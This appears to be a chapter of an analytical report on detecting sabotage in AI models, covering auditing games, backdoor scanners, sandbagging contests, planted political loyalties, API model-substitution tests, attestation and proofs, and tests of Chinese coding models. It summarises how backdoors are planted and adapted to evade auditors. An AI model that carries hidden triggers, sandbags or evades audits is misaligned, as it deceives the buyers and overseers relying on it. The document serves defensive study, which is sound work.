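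People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity with interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

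Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. Buyers who download weights rarely receive the training data, so they would probably do worse. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the agent's score. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 other planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

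In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audits on three models they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or breaking code, and on two harmless models. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. A researcher given two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly.

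The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured it. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide, so the result is little evidence of how well such an audit would work against a supplier that wants to avoid detection.

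### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained in one of two ways not to confess it.

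The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before naming its ten best guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and adding the most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another model write the openings of many texts, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format.

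Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped less, and they made the agent slightly worse on average on the models with the stronger training against confession. An auditor with the weights still has an advantage over an API buyer, because a hosted API may not allow text completion outside the chat format.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the planter trained the model. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A supplier that knew this would choose the second kind of training, so 22.2% is the better estimate of d for deterrence.

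AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. It also gives the auditor ten guesses, which is easier than having to make a single accusation and defend it.

### Scanners for hidden triggers

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find such behaviours. Competing teams wrote programs that estimated the probability that a model contained a Trojan, and a government laboratory ran the programs on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

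The programme's main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen sabotaged model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect program scores 1 and guesswork scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' best programs each scored 1. When the organisers then tried these four programs on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5.

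A program that scores 0.5 generally flags honest and dishonest suppliers equally often, so penalties based on it do not deter sabotage. A saboteur who needs the behaviour to work only some of the time may therefore be much harder to deter. However, in an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable triggers lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

The teams mostly looked for statistical anomalies in the weights or tried to reconstruct the trigger. Searching for anomalies was quick but became less effective as models grew. Reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, but it required far more computation. False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because models can develop trigger-like weaknesses by accident, as when an image classifier learns to associate cows with grass. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved security problem because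 there are too many possible triggers to search.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that narrows this search. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner extracts some of this text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they disturb the model's normal processing. It needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. An incomplete trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

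*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 sabotaged models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since even a true rate of 21% would produce no false alarms in 5% of such tests. Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well on triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code.

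In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. They trained about 800 models with backdoors and tested a list of possible triggers made up of about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This method cannot find a trigger that is not on the list. Three more sophisticated search methods never recovered a trigger.

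A string that produced the bad behaviour was often not the planted trigger. In one model trained to label dangerous requests as safe, 97% of random strings had the same effect. In another, the planted trigger was a reference to Joe Biden, but references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama worked up to 97% of the time. A buyer might reject such a model anyway, but finding one of these strings would not prove that someone had planted a backdoor.

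Other methods compare the suspect with a public model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) trained a public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. These prompts are often close to the trigger in meaning. They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the top ten from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The score was 0.34 for one well-known backdoor and 0.80 for another, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for a random order.

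These scores show that the method can direct an auditor to the right area, but they aren't detection rates. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included some prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly training a small part of a suspect model can also bring out hidden behaviours without the trigger, though nobody has yet compared this with other auditing methods.

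### When the planter adapts

In most of these experiments, the planter made little effort to defeat the method under test, as a supplier with access to published scanners could. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method that reads the weights without running the model, against both ordinary backdoors and ones adapted to evade it. In small, old models, the method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors but found none of it in the 16 adapted ones. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight adapted models for which Khilar reports its reliability.

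*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several methods on the same backdoors. Each method compares the suspect model with its base model and returns a ranked list of words that might describe the change. The best method, which compares the models' weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise it.

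Methods that compare outputs or internal activity on ordinary text failed when the planter had trained the model to leave no trace there. Comparing weights still worked in that case, but it failed after other changes to the model that did not defeat the output and activity comparisons. No method worked against both kinds of evasion. In an idealised case where each method catches every planter except one prepared for it, an auditor who always uses the same method has a d of 0. An auditor who secretly picks between the two at random has a d of 0.5, unless the planter can manage both evasions at once.

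Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained honest models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger as highly in these models as in the sabotaged ones. It had detected that the model had learned to recognize the phrase, which is not evidence of sabotage. Without the honest models, the researchers would have counted the method as a success.

Adapting to evade detection does not always work, and it can weaken the hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues could not train a model to evade their own method without this happening. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to stay close to the original on ordinary inputs. This hardly affected backdoors that made the model's tone negative, at least in smaller models. But a trigger meant to stop the model refusing harmful requests worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the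 disguise. In the game, such a loss of reliability lowers the supplier's gain g, so a detection method can help deter sabotage even if the supplier can evade it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the toughest published contest, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A planting team prepared five models to defeat the auditors. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the planting team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

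With the weights and 160 person-hours, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, and found the other sandbagger. They still judged only two of the five models correctly, so they presumably caught both sandbaggers and again accused every honest model.

### What cryptography rules out

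Better methods might close some of these gaps, but every method has limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no test that runs in a feasible time can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. For these backdoors, every feasible audit has a detection rate almost equal to its false-alarm rate.

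The result that covers the most models concerns auditors who can only send inputs and see outputs. A malicious supplier can give any model a hidden behaviour that responds only to inputs with a valid digital signature. Without the supplier's secret key, finding such an input is as hard as forging the signature. This seriously limits API audits, but an auditor with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

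Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for auditors who have the weights and even the training data. It covers only certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, where the supplier can tamper with the randomness. Developers don't train today's language models this way.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to deliberately scrambled models. The result for language models also assumes a reliable way to hide signals in ordinary-looking text. A buyer could refuse scrambled models. These theorems therefore do not show that a normally trained language model with published weights can contain an undetectable backdoor, but they rule out any general guarantee that an audit will find one.

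### Removing a behaviour without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that removal can work even on cryptographically undetectable backdoors, under certain assumptions about the true pattern the model is supposed to learn. These assumptions are hard to check for a general-purpose language model.

Removal affects deterrence by lowering the supplier's gain. If it works with probability r, the gain from sabotage that passes the audit falls on average from g to (1 − r)g. The deterrence threshold becomes

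(1 − r)g/((1 − r)g + L).

If a supplier gains 10 from successful sabotage and loses 40 when caught, removal that works 90% of the time lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence from 0.2 to 0.024. A buyer whose audits detect half of all sabotage would then need to audit only 5% of models instead of 40%. Removal also causes no false alarms, because it doesn't involve accusing anyone. But removal alone can't deter sabotage, because a supplier that risks nothing will accept even a small chance of success.

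Experiments in removing sabotage have had mixed results. In the UK game, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, so removal was more reliable than detection. The training sometimes improved honest models too, which confused the auditors but would not harm a buyer. However, the auditors knew which tests to examine and had correct answers to train on, while a buyer who suspects some unknown behaviour has neither.

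In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears, and found that standard safety training failed to remove their backdoors. Reese and colleagues note that training on adversarial examples sometimes taught these models to recognise the trigger more precisely. *IU* (2026) tested a backdoor against three removal methods, including further training. In most tests, the methods reduced the backdoor's success rate by less than 5%.

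TrojAI scored removal by multiplying the proportional drop in the trigger's success rate by the share of the model's general ability that remained. A perfect method would score 1. The best entry for language models scored 0.52, only slightly above the 0.45 for an entry labelled as an example.

### How much a supplier would have to lose

If a buyer audits every model, sabotage stops being worthwhile once the supplier's loss relative to its gain, L/g, reaches (1 − d)/d. If false accusations harm a supplier as much as correct ones, the ratio must reach (1 − d)/(d − α). The table applies the second formula to the measured rates where a false-alarm rate is available, and the first otherwise. A dash marks a missing false-alarm rate.

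| Experiment | Planted behaviours found | Honest models accused | L/g needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game, human teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | – | 0.33 |
| Same game, one AI agent | 13% of runs | – | 6.7 |
| Same game, pooled AI agents | 42% | – | 1.4 |
| Overt saboteurs, researcher and agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% of runs | – | 0.72 |
| AuditBench, hardest models | 22.2% of runs | – | 3.5 |
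| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 0.14 |
| ToxScreen, trigger ranked first | 14 of 28 | – | 1.0 |
| UK sandbagging game, before training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | No loss is enough |
| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | 14 of 14 | – | 0 |
| Khilar, adapted backdoors | 0 of 16 | – | No loss is enough |

Except in the two cases where no loss is enough, a supplier would be deterred if it lost about seven times its gain when exposed, and often a much smaller loss would be enough. The required ratio of loss to gain rises if the buyer audits only some models. With AuditBench's best tool, the ratio would be 0.72 if the buyer audited every model and 3.3 if it audited 40% of them.

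The zeros in the last column are uncertain, because an auditor who finds only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5% of the time. At a 37% detection rate, the supplier would have to lose 1.7 times its gain from sabotage to be deterred.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in these games, where a large share of the models had what the auditors were looking for. Suppose 2% of suppliers commit sabotage, as in the basic game, and an audit with AuditBench's best detection rate falsely accuses 5% of honest suppliers (an invented figure). Only 19% of its accusations would be correct, so a buyer would need further evidence before imposing a heavy loss on a supplier.

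The real d against a skilled saboteur is probably lower than most of these rates. Researchers usually add the behaviour to a finished model through brief extra training, which may leave concentrated traces. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when the auditor could compare a suspect model with the one it came from. If the base developer planted the behaviour during the original training, the auditor may have no clean earlier version for comparison. The auditors in these games also knew that at least some of the models probably contained a planted behaviour.

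Other differences suggest a higher d. The agent in AuditBench was small and had little time, and today's models are far more capable. The UK planting team could make clean models look compromised, which a real saboteur usually cannot do to its competitors. A careless saboteur may not test its work against any scanner. Published detection rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how well audits would deter careless or unskilled suppliers, but the results with adapted backdoors are more relevant for a supplier that can test its work against the auditor's tools.

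## Detection experiments: auditors who see only an API

An auditor with only API access has to check both whether the model contains a hidden behaviour and whether the supplier serves customers the same model the auditor tested. Auditors now have cheap and fairly accurate tests for detecting a switched model, but not for detecting a hidden behaviour.

### Searching for a trigger by asking questions

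Suppose a trigger fires on one input in a million. An auditor who sends n random inputs sets it off at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n. With 10,000 inputs the chance is about 1%, and reaching 95% takes about three million. At the prices in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a short question to Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs about $0.0002, so three million would cost less than $600.

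A supplier can easily choose a rarer trigger, such as three random tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 such triggers, and trying each once would cost about $190 billion. The auditor would also have to recognise the bad answer, which is difficult if the model only ranks one job applicant slightly too high.

A trigger can be very rare in tests but common in use. For example, a supplier who wants to harm a particular bank could use the bank's name as the trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses behaviours that almost never appear during evaluation but appear reliably after deployment. It derives lower bounds on the number of queries an auditor needs, whatever the design of the trigger. These bounds describe the worst case, and a careless saboteur may be much easier to catch.

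Some methods try to make the model produce the trigger itself. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each answer back to the model as the next question, up to ten times. The text drifts away from the starting prompt and towards the fine-tuning material, which may include the trigger. With 20 ordinary starting prompts, they found backdoors in five of six small open models. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

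A single chain succeeded 19.2% of the time, and two of the 25 detections were false. The test was fairly easy because each model had eleven kinds of backdoor, which produced openly malicious text. A real saboteur might plant only one, with a less obvious effect.

Hasan and Hossain also summarise two earlier methods that scored higher. BAIT looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that output and checks whether the model continues it the same way after many unrelated prompts. Its ROC-AUC, the measure used in TrojAI, averaged 0.98 across 153 models. However, BAIT needs next-token probabilities, which many APIs do not provide, and a supplier can defeat it by training the model to use parts of the planted output in normal answers. ICLScan puts examples of a new backdoor into the prompt, because a model that already has a backdoor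 picks up another more readily. It was almost perfect with 10 to 20 queries, but the auditor has to know what kind of bad output to look for.

### A planted loyalty

Behaviours without a fixed output are harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician. When acting on a user's extreme views would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to do so, even violently, in about 70% of test conversations. They did this in at most 1% of conversations where the views favoured a different politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

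The auditors tried five techniques, such as asking about the loyalty directly or writing the first words of the model's answer, and collected 30 answers per technique from each model. None of the answers revealed the loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, even if they knew which circumstances activated it. When they knew whom the model favoured but not what activated the loyalty, the best technique revealed it in 17% of one model's answers, and about half of the combinations of technique and model revealed nothing. Petri, an AI agent that holds test conversations, could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals when it wasn't given the politician's name.

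The 17% is a rate per answer, so an auditor could do better by repeating the question. Asking about the right politician 30 times would be expected to produce about five revealing answers, and an auditor could work through a list of 1,000 likely beneficiaries with 30,000 questions. Recognising a genuine admission would be harder. Lamerton and Roger checked each apparent success by hand against a behaviour they already knew. When Petri was given full information about the loyalty, it drew answers that looked loyal from the smallest model without loyalty training in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the version trained to be loyal.

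An AI monitor that read samples of the training data found the planted examples, although it became less precise when they were heavily diluted. API buyers rarely receive this data. The API-only team in Anthropic's auditing game did not have it either, and also failed.

### Comparing an API with a reference

Checking whether an API serves the model it names is a much easier problem. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated it as a standard statistical question. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined how a provider might evade such tests by serving a compressed version of the model, switching models for a random share of requests, recognising benchmark questions or limiting the information it returns.

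Newer tests are very cheap to run. Miao and colleagues ask a model to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answer counts with stored counts from the official API. A chi-squared test measures the difference on each question, and a formula combines the five results into one verdict with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

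For the four models in the cost analysis, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over honest service and 15 possible substitutes. The 250 questions cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Collecting the reference answers, which the auditor can reuse, cost at most $0.96 per model.

However, harmless changes can cause false alarms. A reseller may add its own instructions to every request or change how randomly the model picks its words, and either can shift the model's favourites. With moderate changes of this kind, such as requiring answers in a particular format, the test rejected DeepSeek's genuine model at least 99% of the time. These are false alarms because the reseller has not switched the model, though it deserves some blame if it secretly overrides a buyer's settings.

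*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by asking about obscure facts. On questions near the limit of its knowledge, a model often gives the same answer each time, right or wrong, and other models are less likely to give that answer. The auditor sends about 100 to 700 such questions, depending on the model, and counts how many answers differ from the stored ones.

Fang and colleagues' test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It flagged none of 16 honest endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered through one API), and none of 28 in a later round. Zero false alarms in 44 trials is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. When they varied the instructions and settings, their test made no errors in 90 trials, while the method from *Model Equality Testing* flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints. An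 audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, cost $0.67.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues reached 95% detection only when a budget substitute handled at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For a substitute of similar quality, the share had to be at least 22% to 55%. A reseller that recognises audit questions can also send just those to the genuine model. To prevent this, Fang and colleagues write new questions that look like ordinary requests, which cost $7.07 for 3,696 questions covering six models. They do not promise security against a reseller that recognises every question.

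These tests also need a reference that the auditor trusts. An auditor checking a reseller can use the developer's official API. If the developer of a closed model is under suspicion, the auditor has no independent copy for comparison.

### Audits of resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 unofficial resellers whose endpoints appeared in the code of 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that matches a model's answers to those of known models. Eleven endpoints (46%) failed. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

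The true share of substitutions could be lower than 46%. In a controlled trial with known models, the researchers found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints as substitutes and missed 5% of actual substitutes. At those rates, about 47% of the 24 endpoints had switched models. But when Fang and colleagues tried LLMmap, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints. With that false-alarm rate and the same 5% miss rate, the share would be about 23%.

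Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, and their own test flagged seven. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. Among seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, the test flagged five of the cheap versions and one of the expensive ones. This pattern would be expected if resellers switch models to save money, but a mismatch alone does not prove a switch, since hidden instructions or added tools can also change the answers.

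Even the lower estimates of the substitution rate are far above what the basic game predicts when buyers test. If a substitution costs the buyer $500 (an invented figure) and a $0.67 test always finds it, testing is worthwhile once 0.13% of resellers cheat. A substitution rate of 25% is nearly 200 times that threshold. Even an accurate test probably fails to deter these resellers because few buyers run one and a reseller who is caught has little to lose. *Real Money, Fake Models* reports that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, so a reseller who was caught could reopen under another name.

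### Watching for changes after an audit

Buyers can watch for a change of model after an audit by comparing an API's current behaviour with its past behaviour, which works for official APIs as well as resellers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The checks used the APIs' reported probabilities for a single token and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method intended to make such monitoring cheap for a user with no special access.

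A change detector might notice a planted loyalty that questioning the model fails to reveal. On ordinary conversations, the KL divergence between Lamerton and Roger's medium-sized loyal model and the original was 0.0043 per token. By the formula from Harris and colleagues' monitoring game, an ideal monitor would need about 700 tokens to detect this difference at a 5% false-alarm rate. A buyer who sees only text would need far more, because the ideal monitor knows both models' exact probabilities. The buyer would also learn only that the model had changed, and every honest update changes it too.

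A buyer can therefore use monitoring to decide when to repeat an audit, but monitoring cannot replace one. It also misses any sabotage already in the model when monitoring began.

### Trusted hardware

A buyer can ask for evidence of what the supplier ran instead of testing outputs. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this protection now extends to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models. The hardware encrypts the model and the user's data while they are in use. It also produces an attestation, which is a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a buyer can trace the signature back to the manufacturer.

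Encryption slows the work, and much of the delay can come from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, according to research reviewed in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Jin and colleagues found that an older approach, training a small image model entirely inside a protected processor, took about 31 times as long as normal training.

Attestation shifts the buyer's trust from the supplier to the chip maker. A flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key would undermine the attestation. The buyer also has to check that the signed measurement covers the weights the auditor examined, since approved software could otherwise load a different model.

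### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on a chip maker. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. It then sends an answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, but producing it takes a lot of computation.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving one step of a limited form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

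Proving times are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, or roughly 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and *Sable* does not yet keep the weights secret, which a closed supplier would require. FlashProve does keep them secret, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times the time a fast commercial set-up takes to process the prompt.

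*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reduces the supplier's computation by revealing values along a path through the network instead of proving every calculation. The supplier needs about 6 milliseconds to commit to its record, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of the same model. The new method's proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

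Song's system checks a random sample of the computation and of the generated tokens. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half of either, because it targets suppliers that save money by running a smaller model. Reducing the tolerance to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples. Song explicitly excludes suppliers that carry out the full computation and then alter a small share of the output, as a saboteur could do to change one line of code in an answer.

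### Spot checks of recorded work

Jin and colleagues propose spot checks that divide the recorded computation into blocks. For two language models with 14 and 8 billion parameters, recording made fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower and took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block took from 21 seconds to about two minutes.

If the supplier tampers with k blocks and the buyer checks a share π of all blocks, the chance of detection is roughly 1 − (1 − π)^k. Detection therefore depends mostly on how many blocks the supplier has to tamper with.

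| Tampering | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replacing 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Laziness is easy to catch because it affects many blocks, but a saboteur can change only one block, and the chance of detection is then no higher than the share of blocks checked. Jin and colleagues argue that spot checks deter more than these percentages suggest, since a single detection permanently destroys trust. They are assuming that the supplier's loss L is large. With a 50% chance of detection, deterrence requires the supplier to lose at least as much if caught as it would gain by cheating, and an anonymous reseller may not lose that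 much.

Rounding errors are another weakness, because they mean the repeated calculation never matches the original exactly and the check has to allow small differences. Jin and colleagues found that, at the low numerical precision common in AI, these differences were large enough to hide deliberate changes to a model's answers. They recommend checking answers at higher precision.

None of these proofs can reveal a trigger that the developer trained into the weights before committing to them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof about training, but the proof certifies only how well the finished model performs on inputs the auditor chooses. A backdoored model can get a perfect score if those inputs don't contain the trigger.

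### From test results to audit rates

In the API game, the chance that an audit exposes sabotage is d(1 − e), where d is the chance of finding a behaviour in the model under audit and e is the probability that the supplier evades the audit. Identity tests, change monitoring and proofs lower e but do not raise d. The table uses the earlier API example, with a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and a deterrence threshold of 0.091. For an auditor with the weights, d is 0.222, which is AuditBench's result for its hardest models. The other values of d and e are invented.

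| How the auditor looks for sabotage | Check on the served model | d | e | Chance of exposure per audit | Versions the buyer must audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through the API | None | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.005 | No rate is enough |
| Questions through the API | Attestation or proof | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | No rate is enough |
| Examining the weights | None | 0.222 | 0.9 | 0.022 | No rate is enough |
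| Examining the weights | Identity tests and monitoring | 0.222 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 82% |
| Examining the weights | Attestation or proof | 0.222 | 0.05 | 0.211 | 43% |

Even perfect proof that the supplier is serving the audited model cannot make up for an audit that rarely detects sabotage. With attestation and a detection probability d of 0.05, the supplier's loss if caught would have to be about 20 times its gain to deter it. Examining the weights does not help much either if the supplier can show the auditor one model and serve another.

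A supplier that wants to keep its weights secret could let an outside auditor examine them on the supplier's premises, then use attestation to show each customer that the API runs the same weights. API customers would get most of the benefit of an audit of downloaded weights and could split the cost. Identity tests cost less than a dollar, compared with $100,000 for a full audit in the running example, so a buyer can afford to run them on every version, from its own account and with questions it has not used before.

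## Observation: tests of deployed models and the problem of intent

In an auditing game, researchers know which models contain a hidden behaviour because they planted it. Nobody has such a record for the models that companies use. Testers can show that a model serves some customers worse than others, but they cannot easily tell whether anyone intended this. Since 2025, several companies have reported suspicious behaviour in Chinese models, and each of these companies sells something that buyers would want more if they distrusted those models.

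### Weaker code for some customers

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported in late 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. Luria (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* that 27.2% of the model's programs had vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% otherwise. When CrowdStrike asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins.

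A customer would probably not notice a difference of 8 percentage points, since nearly one program in five is vulnerable anyway. A tester would need about 410 programs with the mention of Tibet and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes a broader test that the company, a large US government contractor, ran in May 2026. The test covered four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials. The testers kept the coding task the same and changed a phrase in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. When the phrase mentioned a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%,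 Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

The sample was small for such a large design. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but refusals left only 1,016 that the testers could score for vulnerabilities. Five models, eight tasks, 27 phrases and two languages make 2,160 combinations, so there was less than one scored program for every two combinations. The testers repeated key comparisons up to 15 times, which might be enough to reveal an effect as large as Qwen's but is far too few for one of the size CrowdStrike found. Three of the four Chinese models got worse, but this is also weak evidence, because at least three of the four scores would have risen 31% of the time if each had been equally likely to rise or fall.

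Some of the comparisons also changed more than the customer's nationality. In one set of tests, the testers described the user in several sentences. The American engineer worked under named security standards and took pride in "hardened, production-grade code", while the neutral engineer had no security guidance. A difference in results between these two could come from the request for secure code rather than from nationality. Comparing the American and Chinese engineers is fairer because their descriptions had similar security wording.

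Booz Allen also asked the models to build tools for US agencies working on matters sensitive in China, such as a detector for a Chinese hacking group, and similar tools aimed at Russia. The appendix states that the Chinese models refused the China-related version and accepted the Russian one in every case. But its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80% for the China-related tasks, and two of the eleven China-related tasks have no Russian counterpart in the published list. Users can see a refusal, so it is open censorship.

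Booz Allen saw no backdoors in the code and acknowledges it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. It nevertheless recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and promotes its own model-testing tools in the same report.

Hirundo, Luria's company, ran a narrower and better-controlled test in October 2026. It asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, which stores users' secrets, 190 times for each of several customers. It then attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese defence contractor. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to expose all the stored secrets to anyone with an account. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than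 those of a neutral customer.

The comparison between the two contractors is good because only their nationality differs. But with 190 apps for each, a gap of 19% is statistically significant at the 5% level only if more than about half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable. The test with the security instruction used only 70 apps per prompt, and its gap of 27% is significant only if the starting rate was similarly high. Hirundo also tested only one task.

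Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working apps as often as the original. Luria takes this as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights. That conclusion, at least, is fairly safe, since Hirundo ran the model itself and no hosting service could have interfered.

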